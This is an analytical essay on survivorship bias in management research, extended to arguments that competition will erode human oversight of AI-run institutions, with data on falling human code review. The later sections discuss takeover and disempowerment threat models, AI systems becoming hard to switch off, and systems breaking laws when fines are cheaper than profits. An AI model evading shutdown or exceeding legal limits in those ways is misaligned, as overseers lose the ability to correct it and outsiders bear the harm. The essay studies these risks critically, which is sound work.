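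Watching firms for longer exposes the lucky ones if each year's luck is independent of the last. In the example of the 2,000 firms, the 500 surviving adopters will average 0 in the following year, because half of them will lose 20. But luck can also accumulate, for example when a lucky firm uses its gains to buy better equipment. *Chance Explanations* describes a quantity that starts at zero and changes each year by a random amount, as likely to be up as down. Over ten years, the most likely outcomes are that it spends all ten above zero or all ten below. The probability of one or the other is about 35 per cent, compared with 6 per cent for five years on each side. A company can therefore stay ahead of its rivals for a decade without any lasting advantage.

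As Alchian argued, copying successful firms can spread useless practices, especially ones that are already common. If 100 firms use one practice and 10 use another, and their results depend only on luck, there is a 91 per cent chance that the best performer uses the more common practice. When other firms copy the best performer, that practice becomes more common still. *Chance Explanations* attributes a similar model of management fads to Strang and Macy. So a practice's popularity is no better a guide to its usefulness than the performance of its users, unless we know that firms did not simply copy it.

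Better records would not remove the problem entirely. According to Krakovsky, Denrell thinks people describe the same behaviour differently once they know how it turned out, calling a decision visionary if it succeeded and reckless if it failed. So a researcher who classifies companies from accounts written afterwards may find more "vision" among the successful ones, even with a complete list of failures.

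### Why older organizations fail less often

Survivors can also mislead us about the effects of age. Companies' risk of failure tends to rise at first and then fall as they get older. The management scholar Daniel Levinthal showed in 1991 that this pattern can arise even among organizations that start out identical and never learn anything. The pattern alone is therefore not enough to show that older companies have learned something, or that their rules and routines are part of what they learned.

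In his model, as *Chance Explanations in the Management Sciences* describes it, each organization starts with the same stock of "organizational capital". Random events, such as changes in demand or a competitor's moves, then add to it or reduce it. An organization closes when its capital falls to a lower limit. At first few organizations close, because it takes a run of bad luck to use up the initial stock. Closures then become more frequent as the unlucky ones reach the limit. Eventually most of the survivors have been lucky enough to build up a large reserve, so the rate of closure falls.

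A simplified version with invented numbers makes the pattern easy to calculate. Each company starts with 2 units of capital. Every year it has a one in four chance of gaining a unit, a one in four chance of losing one, and an even chance of no change. It closes when it has none left. The probability that a company still open at the beginning of year t closes during that year works out as:

h(t) = (t − 1)/(2t(t + 2))

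| Year | Chance of closing that year |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 6.3% |
| 3 | 6.7% |
| 5 | 5.7% |
| 10 | 3.8% |
| 20 | 2.2% |

About 47 per cent of the companies are still open after twenty years. Their capital averages 4.3 units, more than twice what they began with, but the average for all companies, counting closed ones as zero, is still exactly 2. If these survivors happen to have a two-signature rule, an observer could easily credit the rule with making them resilient.

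The review argues that neither learning nor permanent differences between strong and weak companies can explain the initial rise in failures, whereas Levinthal's model explains both the rise and the fall. This favors the model, but it doesn't show that real companies learn nothing, since a company could start with a reserve, suffer random shocks and also learn. We can test for learning by comparing old and young companies with the same capital. In Levinthal's model they are equally likely to fail, because luck affects the future only through the capital it leaves behind. If the older ones still failed less often, something other than their reserves would be protecting them.

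### What repairs the inference

The most basic remedy is to start with all the companies founded in a given year, record which of them have the trait, and follow them until they close or the study ends. Researchers who did this with the 2,000 firms would have seen that the practice did not raise average results and that half of its adopters closed. They also need the final accounts of the firms that closed, since leaving out those firms' worst year would restore part of the bias.

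To find out whether the trait caused closures, researchers need a complete list of closures and a comparison between companies that adopted the trait and companies that did not but were similar in whatever else affects survival, such as size, industry and financial health.

Comparing survival rates can also mislead when companies adopt a trait some time after their founding. Suppose 1,000 companies open in the same year, and one in ten of those still open closes every year, whatever rules they have. After five years 590 are left, and half of these, 295, introduce a useless rule. By the tenth year 174 of the adopters are still open, and so are 174 of the companies that never adopted the rule. Measured from the founding, 59 per cent of the adopters survived for ten years, compared with 25 per cent of the other 705. The difference arises because a company had to survive for five years before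 it could adopt the rule. We can correct for this by starting the count in year five and comparing the 295 adopters with the 295 other companies that were open then. Both groups then have the same survival rate.

Companies may also introduce a rule because they are doing well and can afford a finance department to run it. Comparing adopters with companies that had equally good results beforehand helps, as long as managers did not know something about the future that was missing from the accounts. The comparison is safer if something other than a company's success determines whether it adopts the rule. For example, a bank might choose at random which borrowers must introduce a two-signature rule this year and which must do so next year.

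### Quality certification in California

*Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) makes several of these corrections in a study of what happens to companies and their employees after certification under ISO 9001, an international standard for quality management. Using records from California, the study matched companies that adopted the standard with others that did not, and found that the adopters later went out of business at a far lower rate.

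To find matches, they estimated how likely each company was to adopt the standard in a given year. They based the estimate on the company's sales, payroll, employment, wages and injury record over the previous two years, the riskiness of its employees' occupations, and its industry and region. They paired each adopter with a company that had not adopted the standard and followed both from the year of adoption. Starting in that year avoids crediting the standard with the years that adopters had already survived. The survival data run to 2003.

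In one of Levine and Toffel's analyses of survival, which covered 1,244 companies, the odds of surviving were about 17 times as high for adopters as for the others, after adjusting for size, industry, region and occupational risk. The adopters' probability of survival was about 4.5 percentage points higher. Both figures can be right because few companies in either group closed. For example, if 99.7 per cent of one group survive and 95 per cent of another, the odds of survival are about 17 times as high in the first group.

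Comparing companies only with their own matches raised the odds ratio to about 21, but this analysis used just 94 companies, because pairs in which both members survived contribute nothing to it. A third analysis, which took account of when each company closed, put an adopter's risk of closing at about 5 per cent of its match's. The reported standard error implies a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 1 to 25 per cent. An adopter's risk was therefore probably at most a quarter of its match's, but the estimate is too imprecise to narrow the size of the difference much further.

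Levine and Toffel found almost no difference between adopters and their matches on two commercial credit measures in the year of adoption, which counts against the explanation that healthy companies adopt the standard and struggling ones don't. On a four-point scale of creditworthiness, the adopters in the survival sample averaged 2.48 and their matches 2.49. Neither measure helped predict which companies would adopt. The matching was not perfect. In the somewhat smaller sample used to study employees, the adopters' typical payroll was about 13 per cent higher and their injury costs had been rising faster. But differences of this size could hardly account for such a large gap in survival.

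Differences in owners' plans might explain the result. An owner who means to retire and close the business in two years has little reason to pay for certification, even if the company pays its bills on time. The adopters would then be companies whose owners expected to stay in business, which nobody could tell from their credit records. The size of the result makes this explanation more plausible, since it is hard to believe that a management standard alone removes most of the risk of closure.

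If certification does keep companies open, the reason may be that some customers buy only from certified suppliers, rather than that certification improves quality management. A company could then survive because of its certificate while changing little about how it works. In Sober's terms, there would be selection for the certificate but only selection of the quality procedures that come with it.

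The study is still far better evidence than a list of successful companies with certificates, because it includes companies that closed and accounts for some of the most obvious differences between adopters and other companies. It is good evidence that adopters are more likely to survive than otherwise similar companies, and weaker evidence that the standard protects them by improving quality.

### Companies whose owners do not run them

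Economists have often inferred that a form of organization is efficient from the fact that it has survived. Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, start from a general criterion that they credit to Alchian. They hold that, "absent fiat", the form of organization that survives in an activity is the one that can charge customers the least for what they want while covering its costs. They use this criterion to explain why so many organizations, such as large corporations with thousands of shareholders, are not run by their owners.

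When managers run a company they don't own, they spend other people's money and may spend it on themselves. Fama and Jensen argue that such companies survive partly because they allow some people to specialize in managing and others in bearing risk. They argue that these companies also survive because they share a way of keeping managers in check. Managers propose and carry out decisions, while others, such as a board of directors, approve the decisions and monitor the results.

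This argument concerns which forms of organization exist, not how profitable the survivors are, so it avoids the error in the example of the 2,000 firms. But to infer that the corporation won because of its low costs, we would need to know which other forms competed with it and how they fared. The separation of ownership and control may also be a result of success. A founder whose company succeeds may sell shares to pay for further growth, and the heirs may sell the rest. Separation would then be common among large companies even if it contributed nothing to their success.

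Corporations may not meet the condition "absent fiat." *The Invention of Corporate Governance* (Ma and Shleifer, 2025) contrasts two views of how to control managers. Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means, who documented the separation of ownership and control in 1932, worried mainly that managers would enrich themselves through dealings with their own companies, and looked to the law to stop it. Michael Jensen and William Meckling, in 1976, emphasized private arrangements such as financial incentives. If Berle and Means were right, corporations with scattered shareholders survive partly because courts and legislators protect those shareholders. Their survival would then be evidence that the form works with this protection, but not that a board's monitoring would be enough without it.

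We could examine this by comparing companies with and without an independent board under the same laws, and then companies with similar boards under different laws. If an independent board reduced failures only where shareholders could also sue, the reduction would depend on both the board and the law. Without some such comparison, the explanation risks becoming circular, because we would infer that the corporation is the cheapest form from its survival and then explain its survival by its low cost. Fama and Jensen avoid this circularity to the extent that they identify a specific arrangement, the division between managing and monitoring, since we can look for organizations that lack it and see what happens to them.

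### Audits before the law required them

Independent audits seem to offer a clearer case, because companies had them before any law made them compulsory. Watts and Zimmerman (1983), in *Agency Problems, Auditing, and the Theory of the Firm*, used this history to support an explanation from agency theory, which studies what happens when one person acts on another's behalf. Investors who can't watch a manager will expect to lose some of their money and will pay less for shares. A manager who wants to raise money can therefore gain by hiring someone to check the accounts, even though the audit makes it harder to steal.

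The early audits rule out the simplest rival explanation, that companies have auditors only because governments require them. They also show that some people thought an audit was worth paying for when it was optional. This is better evidence than the fact that nearly every large company has an auditor today, since a legal requirement would produce that result whether or not audits did any good.

But the existence of voluntary audits does not show that they reduced theft or helped companies survive. The investors may have wrongly believed that audits prevented fraud, or companies may have copied the custom from older organizations because it looked respectable.

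We still need a comparison with similar companies of the same period that had no audit. For each group, we would want to know how many companies opened, how much money they raised and on what terms, how often their managers stole from them, and how many closed. Suppose 80 of 100 long-lived trading companies had audits. If 80 of 100 short-lived ones did too, the audits probably made no difference to survival. If only 30 did, we would then ask whether the long-lived companies were also larger or had better-connected founders.

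The historical record could itself be biased. Companies that lasted had more time to produce documents and more reason to keep them, and an audited company would have left audit reports. A small unaudited partnership that collapsed after two years might have left nothing. Historians could then find audits in most of the companies they study even if most companies of the time had none. Court records of bankruptcies would help correct this bias because they include companies that failed.

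A comparison between countries could also help. In *Auditing and Audit Firms in Germany before 1931*, Evans (2003) notes that agency theory is supposed to explain how the independent audit developed in Britain and the United States. She uses the theory as a loose framework for studying Germany, where auditing had a "peculiar development". If investors relied on auditors to watch managers in one country and on banks in another, auditors and banks would be functional equivalents, and the need for supervision alone could not explain either country's choice.

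### When survival is good evidence

A defender of arguments from survival could accept all this and reply that a trait that has lasted for decades under real competition is probably not very harmful. We can state fairly exactly when this is right, and a calculation shows how much the argument establishes. Suppose half of all companies have some rule, and 10 per cent of companies without it close each year. New companies are as likely to have the rule as existing ones, and no company adopts or drops it later. The table gives the share of companies with the rule after 50 years, depending on how the rule affects their closure rate.

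| Closure rate of companies with the rule | Share with the rule after 50 years |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.3% |
| 12% | 25% |
| 10.2% | 47% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 9.8% | 53% |

If half of the companies still have the rule after 50 years, it can't have doubled their risk of closure, and it is unlikely to have raised the risk even to 12 per cent. But the figures in the last three rows are so close that we could hardly tell a slightly harmful rule from a useless or slightly helpful one. Survival is therefore much stronger evidence against serious harm than for a benefit.

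The calculation does not apply if companies keep copying the rule from one another, a regulator imposes it or someone covers the losses it causes. If we know roughly how common the rule was at the start, and companies with and without it competed for the same customers, a large increase in its share through closures and growth is evidence that it helped, or that something closely associated with it did. The evidence is stronger if the rule's share rose in several industries that had different starting shares and little contact with each other, because one lucky company could not then explain the pattern.

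These checks are needed even when competition is harsh. Studies have found that organizations exposed to more competition later become more likely to survive, and the sociologist William Barnett attributes this partly to learning. *Chance Explanations in the Management Sciences* describes an alternative that Barnett himself suggested, which is that competition may push organizations into changes that are as likely to weaken them as to strengthen them. Those that weaken themselves tend to close, so the survivors are stronger on average than organizations that never faced the competition, even though the changes did not improve the average organization. Some of the survivors' new rules would have helped them and others would only have been adopted alongside those, and we could not tell which were which from how intense the competition was.

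An organization's survival also doesn't show who benefits from its practices. A company might gain an advantage by paying its suppliers late, or by selling a product whose defects appear only after ten years. Competition could make such practices common even if customers or suppliers lose more than the company gains. When Fama and Jensen say that the surviving form charges customers the least, they are making a further claim, which we would have to check against actual prices.

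## The argument that competition will remove human oversight from AI-run institutions

Arguments from survival usually explain a trait that organizations already have, but some writers on artificial intelligence use them to predict one. These writers expect AI systems to make most operating decisions in many companies and public bodies, and they expect competition to remove human oversight from these AI-run institutions. Human oversight means that people have the information and authority to review, refuse or stop an AI system's actions. In a company with a two-signature rule, for example, an AI system might prepare and sign each payment while a person gives the second signature. These writers predict that companies will end up without that person, even if nobody in charge wants to lose her.

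### Why competition might remove it

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, describes how competition could remove human oversight in a scenario he calls speculative. Companies start by letting AI systems write emails and later let them make strategic decisions. At first people check the output carefully, but after months or years with nothing to correct, they remove the checks "in the name of efficiency". They then give the systems open-ended tasks, bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. Companies with less capable systems copy better ones, and companies and countries that resist lose out to those that don't.

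Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, give economic reasons for expecting competition to remove human oversight. They think AI systems will eventually make better and faster decisions about investments and supply chains, so companies that keep strict human oversight would be at a significant disadvantage. A company can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power, while a human expert needs years of training. Employing people also brings taxes and safety rules that mostly do not apply to AI. Once firms and workers expect a task to be automated, they have less reason to invest in the human skills it requires, which makes automation even more likely. Kulveit and colleagues also doubt that oversight would achieve much, because AI systems will probably do too much work, too quickly, for people to follow.

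Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, likewise warn that competition could push companies and nations to "cede control to AI systems" even though this is in nobody's interest. They class this danger as environmental or structural, to distinguish it from intentional harm.

The AI researcher Andrew Critch develops the structural side of the argument furthest in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). He imagines software that lets managers automate their own jobs. Companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated companies increasingly trade with each other, until they form a "production web" that needs no input from outside, and their own boards cannot tell whether the companies still serve humanity. In one variation, engineers lose their jobs before managers do, and in another, the banks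 automate themselves instead of being bypassed. Every version ends the same way because companies are under competitive pressure to produce more.

Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends towards the same result no matter who carries out each step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant, which gets there even if one member wanders off for a while or someone else takes the lead. He thinks such a process probably has a control loop behind it, and that competitive pressure could be that loop, since it eliminates slower ways of producing things, including human ones. This proposed feedback mechanism resembles Stinchcombe's idea of one end reached by several means. But Stinchcombe wanted to observe people replacing one means with another, while Critch's alternative routes come from stories he made up, which illustrate his idea but aren't evidence for it.

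### Expected savings, copying and displacement

In Elster's terms, the trait X is that an institution lets its AI system act without human approval. The effect Y is lower cost and faster action, and the beneficiary Z is the institution. It is easy to believe that X has this effect, since approval takes time and wages. Elster's remaining question is how the savings would keep human approval out of an institution or spread its absence to others. The scenarios above contain three answers, often within the same paragraph:

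- *Expected savings*: managers remove human approval because they expect to save money.
- *Copying*: institutions copy rivals that have removed it.
- *Displacement*: institutions that keep it shrink or close.

If managers remove human approval because they expect savings, the explanation is intentional. It doesn't require selection or even a competitor, because a monopoly or a tax office could remove approval for the same reason. The managers in Hendrycks's scenario also act on an expectation, since they stop checking when a clean record leads them to expect no mistakes. Like the directors who reviewed their payment rule after five years, they could easily be misled. If an AI system has a 6 per cent chance each year of attempting something ruinous that a human check would stop, about 73 per cent of institutions (0.94⁵) will see no such attempt in five years.

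A manager may also remove human approval because she expects her rivals to do so and beat her. Competition then affects her decision only through her belief in it, which could be false. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticizes scenarios of this kind for leaving out how people interpret what is happening. He recalls Merton's self-fulfilling prophecy, in which customers who believe their bank will fail withdraw their money and so make it fail. If every board believed that institutions with human oversight were doomed, they might all abandon it, even though none of them would have lost customers by keeping it.

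Institutions can copy their rivals without any of them going out of business, but they have to be able to see how those rivals are doing. Hendrycks uses web browsers as an example of evolution outside biology. Internet Explorer died out after users abandoned it, but Microsoft carried on by copying the winner, and now offers a browser built on the same technology as its rival Chrome. The actual effect of dropping human approval helps to explain why the practice spreads if institutions adopt it because they see that their rivals' costs have fallen, but not if they are only following a fashion.

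Displacement is the only one of these processes that doesn't depend on what the people running the institutions want. Even if a board is committed to human oversight and refuses to copy other institutions, its customers may leave for a cheaper competitor. Displacement does require that customers want the cheaper service and, like any selection process, that the institutions differ. If they all remove human approval in the same year to save money, no institution with human approval remains to be displaced.

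How to prevent the loss of human oversight depends on which process is causing it. If managers remove oversight because they expect savings, better evidence about the risks might change their minds. Under displacement, persuading one board to keep human approval only means that its institution shrinks while competitors without it grow. Critch similarly thinks that giving each participant good preferences is worthwhile, but that somebody also has to reduce the competitive pressure or find ways for the competitors to cooperate.

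### What a forecast needs

Someone explaining an existing trait can look for traces of the feedback that sustains it, but a forecaster has no such traces and needs grounds for thinking the mechanism will operate in future conditions. A forecast that human approval will be displaced therefore needs more than evidence that approval costs money. The cost has to be large enough to affect growth, the law has to let institutions operate without approval, and the failures of those that do have to be rare or minor enough not to cancel the gain. These conditions have to hold for as long as displacement takes, which could be decades if it happens only through closures.

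Hendrycks thinks we can predict a good deal without knowing how future AI systems will work. He points out that people predicted eclipses before they understood gravity. Cohen similarly argues that enough evidence can support a functional explanation before anyone knows the mechanism. But astronomers had records of many earlier eclipses, whereas nobody has a comparable record of AI-run institutions that kept or dropped human oversight and then prospered or failed.

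Hendrycks does offer one historical trend. Deep Blue, the chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, and large language models learned arithmetic and programming from text. He thinks people had less oversight at each step because developers competed to build the most impressive systems. The trend is evidence that developers will accept systems they understand less well in exchange for better performance. However, developers chose these systems for the results they expected, so this is not a case of displacement. A system that nobody fully understands may also still need a person's signature before it can make a payment.

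Jedlička mainly objects that Kulveit and colleagues extrapolate current trends and allow only for positive feedback, which amplifies a change. He says they leave out negative feedback, such as political opposition, which might slow or reverse it. He cites the historian Alex Roland, who argued that a new technology creates possibilities but people decide whether to pursue them. Jedlička expects people to organize for and against AI, countries to take different paths, and some users to react against pressure to adopt it. These conflicts might begin before the technology is ready, simply because people expect it.

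This criticism is partly fair. Kulveit and colleagues do ask why people would not notice the danger and coordinate. They answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion, and that this influence would make them wealthier still. This could cause opposition to fail, but they do not show that it will. Jedlička's forecast has the same weakness. Societies have sometimes resisted technologies, so resistance is possible, but a list of ways it might arise does not show whether it would be strong enough to keep human approval in a payments department.

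### Faster growth against a chance of ruin

Even if displacement does operate, it could favour either side. In an invented example, institutions with human approval grow by 10 per cent a year and never fail. Institutions without it grow by 15 per cent, but each of them has a chance p every year of making a mistake that ruins it. A large group of unsupervised institutions then grows by a factor of 1.15(1 − p) a year. The two groups grow equally fast when:

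1.15(1 − p) = 1.10, so p = 1 − 1.10/1.15, or about 4.3%

The table shows the position after five years if each institution starts with a size of 1. The last column gives each group's total size as a multiple of its starting size.

| | Still open | Size of each survivor | Size of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| With human approval | 100% | 1.61 | 1.61 |
| Without it, p = 2% | 90% | 2.01 | 1.82 |
| Without it, p = 6% | 73% | 2.01 | 1.48 |

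The unsupervised group's share rises slowly at 2 per cent and falls slowly at 6 per cent. If the two groups start out equal in size, its share after twenty years is 62 per cent in the first case and 41 per cent in the second.

The 6 per cent case is more awkward for boards because the unsupervised group is losing ground, yet its surviving members have doubled in size while the institutions with human approval have grown by only 61 per cent. A board that looks only at survivors, as in Denrell's account of risky practices, will conclude that it should drop human approval too. Copying can therefore spread unsupervised operation even while displacement is removing it. If just 2 per cent of institutions with human approval abandon it each year, growth in the group that keeps it falls to 7.8 per cent (1.10 × 0.98). The unsupervised group grows by 8.1 per cent (1.15 × 0.94) even before counting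 the institutions that switch to it, so it eventually takes over.

Reinforcement would also favor removing human oversight. Elster's time-horizon argument concerned practices that do harm first and good later, but removing oversight brings the gains first. Managers who judge by results will be satisfied with an unsupervised system until it ruins them.

The example assumes that human approval works. If Kulveit and colleagues are right that people will be unable to follow what AI systems are doing, approvers will sign whatever they receive. Their institutions would then run the same 6 per cent risk as the others while still growing more slowly. As a group, they would grow by 3.4 per cent a year (1.10 × 0.94) instead of 10. Displacement would then remove human approval however dangerous the AI systems were, so the case for expecting oversight to disappear is strongest if oversight has already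 stopped working.

The example also assumes that institutions fail independently. Hendrycks expects many different AI systems, partly because variety spreads risk. But if all the unsupervised institutions relied on one AI model, a single fault could ruin them together. With p at 6 per cent, the whole group would have a 73 per cent chance of doubling in five years and a 27 per cent chance of disappearing. The average result would be the same as before, but in most cases nobody would see a failure until unsupervised institutions were well ahead.

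### Who pays for failures

The chance p covers only mistakes that close the institution that makes them. Suppose an institution with unsupervised AI systems has a 6 per cent chance each year of a serious accident, but in two out of three accidents the victims are customers or bystanders and the institution stays open. Its chance of closing is then 2 per cent a year. Unsupervised institutions now increase their share, even though accidents are as common as in the case where their share fell.

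Hendrycks argues that an AI system instructed never to break the law has fewer options than one that may break it whenever the fines would be smaller than the profits. The second system will generally do better, so companies that use it should too, unless the fines are large and likely. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore propose making AI developers legally liable for the damage their systems cause.

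Liability can make an institution pay for the damage it causes. After a bomb destroyed a Pan Am airliner over Lockerbie in 1988, the security failures that came to light led to expensive settlements, which contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. But an institution cannot lose more than it has. If one worth 50 million causes 500 million of damage, other people bear at least 450 million of it.

Compulsory insurance would close much of this gap. With a 6 per cent chance of such an accident each year, an insurer that covered all the damage would have to charge at least 30 million a year. Few institutions of that size could pay this, so most would have to find a way to prevent the accidents, such as human approval. The law would then make a danger to outsiders into a cost that affects the institution's growth. But competition can put pressure on laws too. In one of Critch's stories, some countries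 relax their rules to attract automated companies, and stricter countries either follow or lose importance.

### Whether people still do the selecting

In *The Selfish Machine?* (2024), the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich object to Hendrycks's use of natural selection. They argue that selection reliably favours selfishness only when nobody decides which individuals reproduce. They grant that AI systems meet Hendrycks's minimal conditions for natural selection, which are much like those for selection among organizations. But dog breeding meets them too, and breeders have produced meek, obedient dogs by not breeding from aggressive ones. Since people decide which AI systems to develop, release and withdraw, Boudry and Friederich compare these systems to domesticated animals. They add that domesticated systems are not necessarily safe, because an army might select for lethality,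 and they agree that AI systems that copied themselves without supervision would be a grave danger.

This is a good reply to Hendrycks's prediction that AI systems will become selfish, but a much weaker one to the prediction about oversight. Domestication means that people control which systems spread, and the dispute is about whether they will keep that kind of control. Breeders also get the traits they select for, and boards that want speed and low costs will choose AI systems that can work without human approval. Their customers could select against human approval without knowing it, by always picking the fastest supplier. Darwin used the term "unconscious selection" for similar cases in breeding, where people change a breed by favouring certain animals without intending the change.

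In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without them. They accuse Boudry and Friederich of assuming centralized control, in passages that Boudry quotes in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* (2026). They argue that where anyone can copy and modify an AI system, users, hobbyists and competitors all do some of the selecting, and markets may reward releasing a product quickly over making it safe. Boudry replies that thousands of farmers bred medieval crops without any central programme. He thinks that many breeders with different tastes are less likely to produce one dangerous type than a single breeder would be. Boudry reports in *What Does AI Want?* that the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* has since published a condensed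 version of his arguments with a short response from Müller and colleagues.

Boudry's reply is convincing where the people doing the selecting want different things. But almost every customer likes low prices and quick service. If human approval makes a service slower and more expensive, many customers could push institutions toward removing it without any coordination.

Another of Hendrycks's arguments bears directly on oversight and does not require any institution to close. He imagines two AI systems, one easy to switch off and the other tightly integrated into an organization's daily work. People are more likely to switch off the first. After some years, the systems still running will tend to be those that are hard to stop, even if nobody chose them for that reason. The institution would still have the authority to stop its AI system but would have lost the practical ability. This is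 closer to Van Parijs's stone on the beach than to a functional explanation, because the system stays in place without necessarily benefiting the institution. Managers who understood the problem could counter it by switching the system off for a day every few months and running the institution without it.

### Substitutes for human approval

Even if institutions need some protection from their AI systems' mistakes, a person does not have to provide it. This is Hempel's problem of functional equivalents, and it is unusually serious here because AI itself makes some of the substitutes cheaper.

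Automated monitoring is the closest substitute for a human signatory. A second AI system could check each payment against the order, the contract and the supplier's past invoices in less than a second, and refuse any that look wrong. If it catches as many errors as a person would, the company avoids the losses without the delay. The main risk is that the second system overlooks the same problems as the first, especially if both come from the same developer, whereas a tired human signatory would perhaps miss different ones.

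Insurance mainly protects the institution's finances, but it may also help prevent mistakes, because an insurer that has to pay for accidents will ask what controls are in place. The insurer has no particular reason to insist on human approval, however. If it finds from its claims records that companies with automated monitoring have fewer accidents than those with human approval, it will charge less for automated monitoring, which gives companies a reason to remove the human signatory.

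An outside audit takes place after decisions are made and covers only a sample of them. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend both internal and external audits, along with several layers of defence, to prevent accidents in organizations that develop and deploy AI. An audit every six months can reveal that a system has been paying the wrong suppliers, but it would come too late to stop a payment that would bankrupt the company.

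Each of these substitutes can give an institution some of the benefits of human approval, but none gives people the authority to refuse or stop an action unless someone designs it to, for example by letting the auditor suspend the system. The substitutes may satisfy someone who values oversight because it prevents expensive mistakes, but they will not satisfy someone who thinks people should remain in control of institutions. Competition gives no reason to expect institutions to share that concern about human control.

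Competition penalizes cost and delay, but some forms of human oversight add little of either, which also weakens the argument that oversight must disappear. Suppose an AI system makes 10,000 payments a day and a person needs three minutes to check one. Checking them all takes 500 hours a day, or more than sixty full-time staff. Checking only the largest 1 per cent takes five hours, which one person can manage. If nearly all the ruinous mistakes would involve those payments, the company keeps most of the protection for a hundredth of the staff time. The gap in growth between the two groups in the earlier example would then be much smaller than five percentage points, and human approval would become worthwhile at a much lower risk of ruin.

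Whether such a compromise would last depends on the kind of mistake the AI system can make. It works for single large payments but fails if the system can ruin the company through thousands of small ones, or through decisions whose importance becomes clear only later. Anyone who forecasts that competition will remove human oversight therefore has to specify which form of oversight they mean. Approval of every action looks much more vulnerable than approval of a few important ones or the power to switch the system off.

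### The claim that oversight will survive because it is useful

An optimist might accept most of this and still argue that human oversight will survive because it prevents disasters. This is also a functional claim about the future, so the optimist has to identify the mechanism that would keep human approval in place.

Boudry and Friederich provide the best material for such an argument. They point out that flying became much safer while airlines competed for passengers. Airlines publish their safety records and investigate every accident, and an airline that lowers its standards risks its reputation and sometimes its existence. Nuclear power also became one of the safest sources of energy per unit generated, although early critics predicted that competition to build cheap reactors would erode safety. Boudry and Friederich conclude that competition need not erode safety if consumers want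 safety, regulators demand it and liability laws punish its absence. Critch also acknowledges that competition has sometimes raised standards.

These cases refute the claim that competition always makes technologies more dangerous, but they are weaker grounds for predicting what will happen to AI. Boudry and Friederich chose two technologies that turned out well. To judge how often competition preserves safety, we would also need to count the ones that turned out badly. They themselves mention two reasons AI may be harder to regulate. It has far more uses than a reactor or an aeroplane, so regulators must anticipate many more kinds of failure, and engineers understand its inner workings far less well.

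The cases also concern safety, which is not the same as human oversight. Competition could make AI-run institutions safer by making their AI systems more reliable, but reliable systems give managers a reason to stop checking. Boudry cites Will Rinehart's argument that competition has given AI companies strong incentives to build better tools for alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people want. Suppose this is right, and better alignment reduces the yearly chance of ruin in the earlier example from 6 per cent to 2. Institutions with human approval would then lose the advantage they had at 6 per cent. Making AI systems more trustworthy could therefore end human oversight sooner.

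The optimist also has to choose which mechanism would preserve human approval. Managers may keep it because they expect it to prevent losses, but a long run without accidents could change that expectation. Unsupervised institutions may fail often enough to become less common, but only if p stays above the break-even point and few institutions copy the survivors. Or a law may require human approval, in which case the practice would depend on lawmakers and enforcement, and could last a long time whether or not it prevented anything.

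Human oversight is more likely to survive where customers or courts want a human being involved, however accurate the alternative. A patient may insist that a doctor approve her treatment, and a judge may want to question the person who authorized a payment. No monitoring system could meet these demands. But a company can meet them with an employee who approves everything without reading it, so they would preserve human oversight only if the patient or the judge could find out whether the employee had the time, information and authority to say no.

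## What the evidence so far shows about human oversight under competition

Software companies provide some of the best early evidence about human oversight, because they already let AI systems write much of their code and keep records of who checked it. A programmer who wants to change a program submits a pull request, a proposed change that colleagues can inspect, comment on and reject. If they approve it, someone merges it into the main program. Researchers can use the records to see whether people review less code as AI writes more of it. It is harder to tell whether competition is responsible for any decline in review, since managers may cut review to save money, copy rivals that have cut it, or keep it and lose customers.

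### One company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal of using AI to double, within a year, the number of pull requests each engineer merged per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the company's records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The study compares each developer's monthly output before and after they started using AI, then subtracts the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had not changed. This removes the effects of lasting differences between developers, such as early adopters' already higher output, and of events that affected everyone at once.

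The average active developer submitted 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026. He and colleagues attribute an increase of about 46 per cent to AI in their main estimate, though the estimate varies a good deal with the method. The company had about three times as many pull requests as before but only one and a half times as many people reviewing them. The share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent.

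We can combine these shares with the growth in volume to get approximate numbers for every 100 pull requests the company used to handle.

| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by a person | 89 | 211 |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Not reviewed by any person | 11 | 99 |
| Reviewed by an AI system | 19 | 260 |

People at the company were reviewing more than twice as many changes as before, and commenting on more of them. But the number of changes that no colleague reviewed had grown about ninefold.

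This is a case of deliberate choice, although the managers may not have set out to reduce human review. Their target was for output, and review fell behind as a side effect. The company then sent more of the review work to automated reviewers and, towards the end of the period, began to approve some changes automatically. Nothing in the study connects these decisions to a rival's actions, and a company without competitors could have made them to meet the same target. The company was also unusually keen on AI and did not limit spending on the tools, so other companies may change more slowly.

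### Review across many organizations

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organizations, most of them prominent AI developers, and measures the share of their pull requests that a person other than the author formally reviewed. For pull requests with no sign of AI, the share stayed at about 80 per cent throughout. For those with signs of AI, it was typically about 8 percentage points lower. This gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few very active people account for it.

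The decline is larger for "fleet operators", apparently people who run many AI agents at once. In early 2024, before such agents were in use, colleagues reviewed about half of these operators' pull requests. The rate later fell to less than 30 per cent, but only to about 40 per cent among projects that were active throughout. So roughly half of the decline comes from changes in which projects the data include, and the rest from existing projects that reduced their review. New projects may start with less review. This resembles the earlier distinction between companies that change their rules and new companies that enter with different ones, although a project becoming inactive is not equivalent to a company closing.

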